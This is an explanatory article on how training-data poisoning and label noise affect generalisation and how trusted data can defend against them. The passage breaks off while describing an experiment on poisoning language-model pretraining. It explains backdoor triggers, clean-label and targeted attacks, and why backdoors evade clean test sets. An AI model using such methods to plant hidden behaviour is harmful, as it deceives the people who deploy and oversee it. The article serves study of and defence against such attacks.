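# How training-data poisoning affects generalisation, and how trusted data can defend against it

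## What training-data poisoning is and what counts as trusted data

Training-data poisoning is the corruption of part of the data a machine-learning model learns from. It can happen by accident, as when tired annotators mislabel photographs, or an attacker can do it on purpose to make the model fail in a chosen way. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2016 Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges on Twitter, less than a day after its public release.

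Attackers get this chance because training sets are huge and come largely from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, whereas dataset builders accept data from them. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it straight to a service that learns from its users. Nobody can check all of that data by hand, but a defender can check a small part of it carefully. The question is how much protection that small part gives compared with the easier approach of keeping the model from fitting any of its data too closely.

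### Fitting old data and predicting new cases

In the standard setting, each training example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Training error is the model's remaining error on these examples. People care more about generalisation, which is the model's performance on new, correctly labelled inputs from the same task. Nobody can collect all of those inputs, so people estimate the error on them using a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error.

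For a model flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, a low training error does not imply a low test error, but it does not imply a high one either, as the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning stresses. Suppose ten of 1,000 emails have the wrong label, and a filter's general rule classifies all 1,000 correctly. Measured against the recorded labels, its training error is 1%. If the filter also stores the exact text of the ten mislabelled emails and returns the recorded label whenever one of them appears, its training error drops to zero. It has memorised every mistake in its data, but it behaves as before on any new email that isn't an exact copy of one of the ten.

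A model memorises when it fits individual training examples that the general pattern does not explain, including wrong ones. It overfits when it fits the training data in a way that makes it perform worse on new inputs. The filter with the list memorises examples without overfitting.

Most learning methods do not isolate their exceptions so well. The one-nearest-neighbour method gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, so it fits every training label, and each wrong label spreads to the inputs around it. Suppose a fraction *p* of the labels is wrong at random, and the true labels follow a clear pattern. With plenty of data, the nearest neighbour of a new input has a wrong label with probability *p*, so 10% noise gives about 10% error on new inputs. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives both this error rate and 2*p*(1 − *p*),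 the error rate measured on a test set with the same noise. The prediction and the test label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so with 10% noise the measured error would be 18%, and a defender with only that test set would think the model's error rate was almost twice what it is.

Theorists call the harmless case "benign" overfitting, the nearest-neighbour case "tempered", and the case where a model is no better than guessing "catastrophic". *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classes many practical methods, including deep neural networks, as tempered. Memorisation is not always a fault, and NIST cites a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that near-optimal generalisation can require it. A rare but correct example may look exactly like a mistake to the learner.

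All of this assumes that training and test data come from the same source, but poisoning breaks that assumption. The model learns from a mixture of good and corrupted data, while its users want it to work on good data. Setting aside a random tenth of the mixture as a test set does not help much, because that tenth contains about the same proportion of poison.

### Kinds of poison, and what would reveal them

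Label noise means wrong labels that arise by chance, with no attacker. A defender can measure it directly by having careful people relabel a random sample of the training data and counting the disagreements with the original labels. To measure the harm it does, the defender needs a test set with correct labels.

In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses the corruption for its effect. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), random label flips can be far less damaging than the worst possible ones. Finding the worst set of flips is computationally intractable, but attackers can approximate it. The poisoning rate, the fraction of training examples that are corrupt, is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows the attacker's goal.

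An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the overall error rate. Goldblum and colleagues describe one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by the words in them. The attacker sends spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages. An attack like this usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST notes, provided the test labels are correct. But it shows up only after the victim has paid for the training run, a point that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make about flipped labels in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

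A targeted attack aims to change the output on one or a few chosen inputs. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes one particular person saying one particular digit. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so only a test on the targets themselves directly reveals the attack, and the defender rarely knows what the targets are. If the attacker targets a whole subgroup of inputs, measuring error by subgroup can expose the attack, but only if the defender happens to choose groups that separate the targeted inputs from the rest.

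A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the best-known early example, BadNets (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier handled normal images well but assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works, as the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. A researcher who planted the trigger can compute this rate in minutes, but a defender must first guess or reconstruct the trigger, because a clean test set of any size won't contain it.

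Those three categories describe the attacker's aim. Attacks also differ in how the poisoned examples look. In a label-flip attack, the inputs are genuine but the labels are wrong, so a second round of labelling by honest people would catch the bad examples. In a clean-label attack, each poisoned example has a label that looks right to a person. For instance, an attacker can alter a photograph too slightly for people to notice, yet move the network's internal representation of it next to that of the target image. Relabelling would not catch this, so the defender has to examine how the model represents the example, or what changes when the model is trained without it. The SpamBayes attack was also clean-label, because the poisoned emails really were spam.

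### Who controls what

Usually, the attacker controls part of the training data and the defender controls the training. The attacker can insert or modify some examples, and sometimes can also choose their labels. To use a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to put its trigger into an input later. The defender decides which examples to use, how much weight to give each, how to train, when to stop, and what to test before release. Cinà and colleagues also consider the case where a customer outsources all of the training to an untrusted contractor. The defender can then do little beyond inspecting and repairing the finished model.

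Researchers often assume the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) also assumes the attacker can see the defender's verified data, but not alter it.

### Regularisation

Regularisation is any restraint on training that limits how closely the model fits its data. The standard example is the L2 penalty, also called weight decay. Instead of minimising the training loss alone, the defender minimises

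$$L_{\text{train}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *w* stands for the model's weights, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the restraint. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, and past some point the model becomes too stiff to learn even the real pattern, a failure known as underfitting.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* illustrates why small weights help with a model that combines the readings of two thermometers placed side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 give nearly the same output as weights of 501 and −499 as long as the thermometers agree, but when they differ slightly, the second pair multiplies the difference by 500. Without a penalty, training will produce the larger weights if they slightly reduce the training error by fitting a chance pattern in the labels. Weight decay discourages this by penalising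 the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second.

The same chapter then fits 200 weights to 300 examples with heavy random noise in their labels. Without a penalty, validation loss fell to roughly 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the data, then climbed to between 1.1 and 1.8 by the fiftieth pass. The range comes from repeating the run in four software libraries. A model that ignored its inputs would have a loss of 1.5. With a penalty of λ = 1/3, the loss after fifty passes was about 0.75 to 1.05.

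Stopping the unpenalised run at its best pass would have worked nearly as well. This is early stopping, another form of regularisation. The example also shows its weakness, because the training loss kept falling throughout and so could not be used to decide when to stop. Another form, data augmentation, trains the model on altered copies of each example, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, so that the model relies less on incidental detail. In fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, developers can also penalise drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before fine-tuning.

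These restraints contain no information about which examples are wrong, so they limit how closely the model fits both clean and poisoned data. They help to the extent that the clean pattern is easier to learn under restraint than the poisoned one. Choosing how strong to make them also requires trusted data.

### The trusted set and its five uses

A trusted set, which some papers call a base set or gold data, is a small set of examples that the defender has verified. The rest of the training data is untrusted because it may contain poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues require the trusted examples to be sound and to represent the real task. They consider this realistic because an organisation can often vouch for a few of its data sources, if not all of them. Their experiments used 500 or 1,000 trusted examples alongside 5,000 training examples. They warn that trusted data of limited quality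 may also limit the model.

The simplest way to use a trusted set is to train on it alone. This keeps the poison out, but the model has few examples to learn from. Any more elaborate defence has to beat this baseline.

A defender who wants to keep the untrusted data can use the trusted set to filter it, removing examples that look wrong by comparison or that harm the model. An early method from the spam-filter work added each candidate example to the training data and rejected it if accuracy fell. This is sound if accuracy is measured on a verified set, but retraining for every candidate is slow. Instead of removing suspect examples, the defender can also give them less weight in training or correct their labels.

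The defender can also keep the trusted set out of training and use it to tune regularisation, choosing the λ or stopping point that gives the lowest error on that set. Trusted data can also help repair a finished model. The defender trains the model a little further on trusted examples, or uses them to find and prune the parts of the network responsible for the bad behaviour.

The defender has only a few trusted examples to divide among these uses. Examples used to choose the filter or λ can't also provide an independent test of that choice, so a careful defender keeps some trusted data back for a final test.

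### Choosing settings on one dataset while training on another

Filtering, reweighting and tuning often share one mathematical form, bilevel optimisation, which means choosing settings by their effect on one dataset while the model trains on another. Write *h* for whatever the defender can set: the single number λ, or a separate weight for every untrusted example. Then the problem is

$$\min_{h}\; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(w^{*}(h)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(h) = \arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{untrusted}}(w, h)$$

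The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights *w*\* that best fit the untrusted data for given settings *h*. The left-hand part is a search for the settings whose trained weights have the lowest loss on the trusted data. With one setting, this can be done by training five models with five values of λ and keeping the one with the lowest trusted loss. With thousands of settings, trial and error is impractical, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues work backwards through a shortened training run to estimate how a small change in each setting would alter the trusted loss, then adjust all the settings at once. The procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best. It can also overfit the trusted set, and that danger is presumably much greater with a weight for each of 5,000 examples than with a single λ.

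Cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, does not remove the need for trusted data. It splits one dataset into parts and tests on each in turn, so if the dataset is poisoned, the test parts are too, and the λ it selects is chosen partly for how well the resulting model predicts the poisoned data.

Attackers use the same form with the opposite goal, choosing poisoned examples so that a model trained on them does as badly as possible on clean data or, in a targeted attack, gives the wrong answer on a chosen input. Many studies kept λ fixed regardless of the amount of poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the damage, because a defender with a trusted set would see the error rise and increase λ.

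## How random label errors affect overfitting

Random label errors are common. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

A large network can fit all the random errors in its training labels. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on standard image datasets with shuffled labels. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the shuffled labels but did badly on new images with true labels. In the same year Arpit and colleagues tracked the accuracy of such networks during training. Accuracy on true labels rose at first, as the networks learned simple patterns, then fell as they fitted more of the shuffled labels.

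### Patterns first, mistakes later

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured when a network learns to recognise the true digits and when it memorises wrong labels. They trained a small network on MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, after randomly changing some of the labels to other digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network still gave the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled training images after five passes through the data. Its test accuracy peaked at 97.3% around the sixth pass. It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by the eleventh pass, half by the eighteenth and nine-tenths by the forty-fourth. By pass 200, its test accuracy had fallen to 85.5%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

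| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Pass with the best accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

With correct labels, 200 passes cost almost nothing, so long training alone does not explain the fall.

The network in the last row still reached 86.3% accuracy with 80% wrong labels because the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits. Among images of a 3, 20% had the label "3" and only about 9% had each of the other labels, so the true label was still the most common. The weight changes that fit the true label add up over thousands of images, while the changes that fit the wrong labels point in many directions and largely cancel. To fit a wrong label, the network has to learn what sets that one image apart from other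 images of a 3, which takes longer.

Once the network has done so, its error rate comes close to the share of wrong labels: 14.5%, 34.1%, 57% and 80% in the four noisy rows. The nearest-neighbour method behaves in roughly the same way.

Baygorrea and Gomes also made every label wrong. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A label that is always wrong still gives information about what the image is not, and the network learned the digits well enough to avoid the right answer almost every time. With labels drawn at random from all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1%.

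Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but this order depends on the training method. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the wrong labels first under full-batch training, where every update uses all the examples instead of a small batch. This happened on both an arithmetic task and MNIST. The paper's explanation is that each wrong label can affect the update more strongly than each correct one. Large networks normally train on small batches, so this exception probably matters more for theory than for practice.

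Random labels don't always make test accuracy fall late in training. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell 2,800 photographs of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks hardly got worse, and reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label. The same pattern appeared when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, so it can't be explained only by cars looking different enough to be memorised separately. A defender therefore can't assume that stopping training early will help.

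### A trace of memorisation in the gradients

A defender without correct labels cannot see when test accuracy peaks, so another sign of memorisation would be useful. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found one in the gradients of individual training examples. An example's gradient gives the direction of weight change that alters its loss fastest. They computed these gradients for the last layer only and measured how many different directions the gradients vary in.

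Let *p*ₖ be the share of the total variation that lies along the *k*-th independent direction. The effective rank is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If the variation is spread equally across ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If 90% of it lies in one direction and 10% in a second, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Early in training, the gradients vary mainly in a few directions, which correspond to patterns that many examples share. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, the variation spreads into weaker directions and the effective rank rises. After the network has memorised those labels, the effective rank falls again. Shrinking gradients alone can't explain the fall, because effective rank doesn't depend on the gradients' overall size.

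Bathula and Joshi trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. The peak effective rank rose steadily with the share of wrong labels:

| Wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 28.9 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 97.1 |

Correct labels also produce a peak, so a defender could conclude little from a high value without knowing the value for the same model and data with correct labels.

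To find which examples raised the effective rank most, the researchers removed one example at a time from the calculation and recorded how far the rank fell. With half the labels wrong, 95.0% of the 100 examples with the largest effect were mislabelled. The figure was 96.2% for a smaller convolutional network but only 69.2% for a vision transformer, which has a different design.

There is good evidence that this method does more than find difficult examples. Bathula and Joshi compared memorised wrong labels with correctly labelled images that had a high loss. Removing a memorised wrong label lowered the effective rank by 0.075 on average, while the high-loss correct images had a slightly negative average effect. However, a high loss is only a rough sign that an image is difficult.

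The method also found real human labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset in which about 39.7% of the labels were wrong. Of the 100 top-ranked examples, 94.4% were mislabelled. Detection across the whole set was weak, with an AUROC of 0.608. AUROC is the chance that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The top 100 contained only about 94 of the roughly 810 mislabelled images among the 2,048 ranked. A defender could use the top-ranked examples to show that a dataset has errors, but not to clean it. Bathula and Joshi say that simpler scores based on loss or confidence can better separate mislabelled from correct examples across the whole set.

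The effective rank also began to rise early on CIFAR-10N, on average 29 passes through the training data before test accuracy began to fall. But the start of the rise was defined as the point where the effective rank had made 20% of its total climb. The total is known only after training has finished, so a defender can't use this measure in its current form to decide when to stop training.

### What the inner layers keep

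A network that has memorised wrong labels and lost accuracy may still hold the general pattern in its inner layers. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the output of one layer. For each class, the probe finds the main directions in the layer's outputs for all training images given that label, correctly or not. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the layer's output for that image.

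In one test, 80% of the MNIST labels were redrawn at random, which left about 72% of them wrong. The trained network classified 34% of test images correctly, but a probe on its later layers classified over 80% correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the network got 25% right and the probe about 75%. The probe was not given the true labels, but it pooled many examples per class, so a single wrong label had little influence. Other simple probes did about as well, including one that compares each new image with the average of each class.

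Their 2026 follow-up tracked this hidden ability through training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy rose with the network's own accuracy until the early peak. Both then fell, but the probe's accuracy fell less steeply and levelled off higher. Early stopping would therefore have kept much of the accuracy that the probe recovers. On MNIST, the early-stopped network's accuracy stayed above 90% even with 80% of the labels redrawn.

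In the follow-up, probes also scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. For ResNet18 with heavy label noise, a probe on some early layers of the untrained network even beat the best accuracy the trained network ever reached. Some of a probe's accuracy therefore comes from the probe itself rather than from anything the network learned.

Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear probe on the last hidden layer and copied it into the network's final weights, which immediately improved many of the networks without further training. A defender would need some trusted examples to choose which layer to probe, because the best layer varies from network to network. The 2025 results are for the layer that did best on correctly labelled test images.

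### When memorised errors spread

A model that fits every training label has stored every mistake in those labels, but the harm depends on whether the mistakes affect its predictions on new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measures the stored noise separately from its effect on predictions. All models that fit every label store the same amount of label noise, which is 0.72 bits per example if 20% of binary labels are flipped at random. To measure how much of this noise affects new predictions, Nikolaou considers retraining the same method on many fresh samples. If the prediction for a given new input never changes, the choice of sample has no effect on it, and the more the prediction varies, the more the noise affects it.

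One experiment compared five methods on an artificial task with 4,096 examples and 15% label noise. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Even an ideal classifier would have a 15% error rate on the noisy test labels. A single decision tree's error rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than that, nearest neighbour's was 12.5 points higher and gradient boosting's was 6.4 points higher. The error rate of a random forest, which averages many trees, was only 0.5 points higher. The fifth method, which looks up memorised labels for training inputs and takes a majority vote for new ones, was 0.1 points higher.

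This defines the three kinds of overfitting more exactly. Overfitting is benign if, as the data grows, the noise stops affecting new predictions and the method's most frequent answer is right. It is tempered if the most frequent answer is right but some of the noise still affects predictions. Nikolaou calls it catastrophic if even the most frequent answer is wrong for some share of inputs, a broader definition than "no better than guessing".

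Theorists have found several conditions that determine which of these cases occurs. One is the number of input dimensions, the separate numbers that describe each input. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* studies two-layer networks trained on data where every input has the same true label, but some labels have been randomly flipped. Overfitting is tempered in one dimension, but benign once the number of dimensions exceeds roughly *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million dimensions, far more than most datasets have.

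With a fixed number of dimensions, smoothness does not make overfitting benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema et al., 2026) proves that if a function fits every noisy label and is otherwise about as smooth as it can be, its error stays above the best possible by at least a fixed amount, however much data there is. The proof assumes the data is spread fairly evenly and covers a limited range of smoothness measures. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a small region around that point. As the amount of data grows, these regions shrink, but their number grows in proportion, so their total size stays about the same.

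Karhadkar and colleagues call this harmful overfitting, a term that covers both the tempered and the catastrophic case. Preferring smooth functions is a kind of regularisation, but it fails here because the function still has to fit every label. Regularisation can help only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the wrong labels.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory identifies a case where fitting every label is best. It concerns kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and each training example. With many examples and many dimensions, the similarities among the training examples split into two parts:

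$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

The matrix *C* holds the similarities that let the method learn the shared rule. The identity matrix *I* links each example only to itself, so it can fit a wrong label without changing predictions elsewhere. In the formulas for new inputs, the ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² has the same effect as an L2 penalty. If the ratio is too small, wrong labels distort the shared rule and early stopping is best. If it is too large, it restrains the method too much, and error falls throughout training but ends higher than it would at the right ratio. At the right ratio, training until every label fits gives the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Nobody has yet explained how large networks might reach a similar balance.

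*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) presents a theory that assumes no preference for simple models. It considers a network picked at random from all those that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could represent the true rule, most of the networks that fit the data behave like that smaller one. When a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on error is roughly the network's width times ε, apart from other factors. This is a tempered kind of result, but the bound is loose. For a network 512 units wide with 1% corruption, width times ε is about 5, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Real training methods also don't pick networks this way.

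Memorising an unusual example can also help if its label is correct. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) studies networks with noise in their inputs rather than their labels. Overfitting is benign for a class when the feature its members share is strong compared with the noise. When that feature is weak, memorised details can still help the network recognise unusual members of the class if those details recur within the class. Otherwise, overfitting is harmful. Regularisation that blocks all memorisation would therefore also remove its benefit for unusual examples.

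### Model size and double descent

As models grow, their test error often falls, rises to a peak around the size where they can just fit every training label, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent, and it conflicts with the advice from classical statistics to keep a model too small to fit its training data exactly. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a larger share of wrong labels makes the peak higher.

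Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples with independent Gaussian features and numeric labels that contain random noise of variance 1. When several models fit the data exactly, training picks the one with the smallest weights. The noise adds an expected squared error of about 1 with 50 features, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 with 200, and 0.1 with 1,000.

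With close to 100 features, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise. To do so, it has to use combinations of features that hardly vary in the training data, which means dividing by numbers close to zero. With 1,000 features, many models fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the features. An L2 penalty adds λ to the small divisors, so even a weak penalty can remove the peak, as Nikolaou found on synthetic and real data. A larger model is not always better, because the figures above count only the error caused by noise, and a model with many irrelevant features can also learn a weaker version of the true pattern.

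Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. In the experiments of *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), this pattern disappeared when the label noise was removed. *Forget Me Not* (2025) attributes the second improvement to correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn. Late in training, most of the examples the network is still memorising have correct labels. A defender who stops training at the first low point in test error prevents the network from memorising many of the wrong labels, but may also prevent it from learning these hard examples.

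### Why averaging helps

Suppose a random 20% of binary labels are flipped, and the training examples closest to any new input share its true class. Copying the label of the nearest neighbour gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Taking the majority among five neighbours goes wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 5.8\%$$

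With 25 neighbours, the error rate is about 0.04%.

Predicting the majority label of the five nearest training examples is a form of regularisation, because the model no longer fits every training label. A mislabelled training example has only one of the five votes on its own prediction. If 20% of labels are flipped, at least three of its four neighbours are labelled correctly 82% of the time, and the majority then gives the true label. The method works without information about which labels are wrong, as long as the correct label is the most common one nearby. If 60% of labels were flipped, the majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single neighbour.

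Averaging can also misclassify unusual inputs. If a kind of input has only two training examples, three neighbours of another class will outvote them even when every label is correct. Using more neighbours makes this worse, just as a larger λ removes more of the real pattern along with the noise.

Averaging whole models works for the same reason. In Nikolaou's comparison, averaging accounts for the gap between a single tree and a random forest. He proves that a majority vote among independently trained models quickly removes the errors that differ between models, but leaves the errors that most of them share.

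Ordinary labelling mistakes can produce shared errors. Suppose annotators mark 40% of spam as legitimate but never make the opposite mistake. An email that is really spam with probability *q* is then labelled "spam" with probability 0.6*q*. This exceeds one half only when *q* is above 83%, so a model that learns these labels perfectly lets through every email below that level. More averaging does not help, but a trusted set would reveal the problem. Nikolaou also shows how to estimate such a one-sided error rate without trusted labels, by comparing the recorded labels with the consensus of several models. This method relies on the consensus being mostly right.

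The five-neighbour calculation also assumes that label errors are independent. An attacker can instead deliberately place three wrong labels among the five nearest neighbours of a single input, which is enough to change the prediction for that input.

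## How deliberate poisoning changes what a model learns

Errors placed by an attacker can do more harm than the same number of random errors, because the attacker chooses where they go. Three wrong labels are enough to reverse a majority vote among the five nearest neighbours of an input, and an attacker can place all three there every time. If three of 10,000 training labels were wrong at random, the chance that all three would be among those five would be about one in 17 billion.

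Choosing which labels to flip also helps an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate. Suppose a filter gives 1,000 training emails scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those above 50 are spam. Training picks the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest labels. If 100 labels flip at random, a cut-off of 50 disagrees with those 100 and a cut-off of 60 with about 180, so the filter still learns the right rule. But if an attacker relabels the 100 emails between 50 and 60 as legitimate, a cut-off of 60 fits every label. The filter then lets through all new spam in that range, which is 10% of all email.

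The cut-off is a simple decision boundary, the line between inputs that a model puts in different classes. The attacker can move it further by relabelling slightly more than half of the emails between 50 and 70. A cut-off of 70 can then fit the labels best, so changing about 10% of the labels causes a 20% error rate.

### A limit on what any learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learning method can rule out this kind of damage once there is enough poison. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − *η*. With probability *η* the attacker supplies it instead and can choose both the input and the label. No method can guarantee an error rate below *e* if

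$$\eta \ge \frac{e}{1+e}$$

For a target error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%.

The proof constructs two different situations that produce the same training data. In a simplified version, 5% of genuine email consists of invoices, and a spam filter has no advance information about whether its users regard invoices as spam. If they are legitimate, the attacker adds invoices labelled "spam" until these make up 4.76% of the training data. The other 95.24% is genuine email, and 5% of that is invoices labelled "legitimate", which is also 4.76% of the total. The training data therefore contains equal numbers of invoices with each label.

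If invoices were really spam, an attacker who added invoices labelled "legitimate" would produce the same mixture. Whichever label the filter gives invoices, it gets every invoice wrong in one of the two situations, and its error rate there is 5%. The original proof uses four kinds of example, but the balance is the same: *η* = (1 − *η*)*e*.

More data, more computing power or a better model can't break this tie. Random label noise is much easier to overcome. Kearns and Li note that for some useful classes of rules, learners can tolerate randomly flipped labels at any rate below one half, because the correct label stays in the majority for every kind of input.

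The limit is also close to the worst that can happen in this model. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that a learner can limit its error to about *η*/(1 − *η*) by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With 1% poison, the error is about 1%. This requires the learner to have the true rule among those it considers, and to have plenty of data relative to the complexity of those rules. A neural network that can memorise its whole training set does not meet the second condition, so the guarantee does not cover it.

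Several other assumptions make the limit a worst case. The attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of genuine inputs and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must also succeed whatever the true rule and the distribution are. A real attacker who controls 4.8% of the data may do far less damage, especially if the learner has prior information about the task.

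The proof also assumes that the learner has only the poisoned data, so it doesn't apply when the learner has a trusted set as well. In the email example, a single correctly labelled invoice settles the question, and a random trusted set of 60 emails has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Rarer cases need a larger trusted set. If the disputed kind of email made up only 0.1% of genuine mail, the defender would need about 3,000 trusted emails for the same chance.

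A learner can also reduce its worst-case error by hedging. If it labels each invoice by tossing a coin, it gets half of them wrong in either situation, so its expected error is 2.5% instead of 5%. Blanc proves that randomised answers can achieve this halving in general. He also considers stronger attackers, who see the whole dataset before they decide what to change. These are the lowest error rates that any learner can guarantee when the poisoning rate is 5%:

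| What the attacker can do | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a random 5% of the examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| See all the data, then replace any 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| See all the data, then change any 5% of the labels | 10% | 5% |

Attackers who choose which examples to change can do twice as much harm to a learner with fixed answers, because they can corrupt genuine evidence as well as add false evidence. If invoices made up 10% of the mail, an attacker could create a tie by relabelling half of them, which is only 5% of the data.

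The 7.5% in the second row falls to 5% if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of inputs, even without labels, which shows how common each kind of input should be. Blanc's method needs more of these inputs than it needs labelled examples, so a small trusted set would not be enough. Randomised answers matter most when one exact input keeps recurring, and otherwise fixed answers can do nearly as well.

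### Why average accuracy can miss an attack

All of these limits concern average error, and a model with low average error can still fail on particular inputs. Suppose a filter learns from 100,000 emails, 100 from each of 1,000 senders, and gives each email its sender's most common label. An attacker adds 101 emails labelled "spam" in the name of one legitimate sender. The poisoning rate is about 0.1%, but the filter now blocks everything from that sender.

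On a correctly labelled test set of 10,000 emails, about ten come from the blocked sender, so accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points. If the filter was 98% accurate before, its accuracy typically varies by chance by about 0.14 points between test sets of this size, so the defender would have no reason to suspect anything. A random trusted set of 500 emails probably wouldn't help either, since it has a 61% chance of containing nothing from that sender.

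Because the attacker could have chosen any of the 1,000 senders, the defender would have to keep the poisoning rate below about 0.1% to guarantee that none of them is blocked, even though the same poison hardly affects average error. Flexible models are more exposed because they learn more things separately. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues proved a general version of this in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). When the attacker knows the target input and the learner does not, the lowest error a learner can guarantee grows in proportion to the poisoning rate multiplied by the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way.

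A backdoor can leave test accuracy unchanged because ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger. Zhao and colleagues point out that deep networks also have enough capacity to fit poisoned examples without losing much performance on clean ones.

The effects of random label errors largely cancel during training, but backdoor examples pair the same trigger with the output the attacker wants, so their effects add up. The network can learn this pairing as a general pattern and apply it to inputs it has never seen. The model has then generalised well from the poisoned examples, and its good performance on clean test data is no evidence against a backdoor.

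### How many documents a backdoor needs

Large language models first learn to predict text from huge collections of public web pages, a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to express the attacker's share of this text as a percentage. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of it, for example, would need far more poisoned text for a larger model. This suggested that attacks would become impractical as models grew.

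Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

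The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

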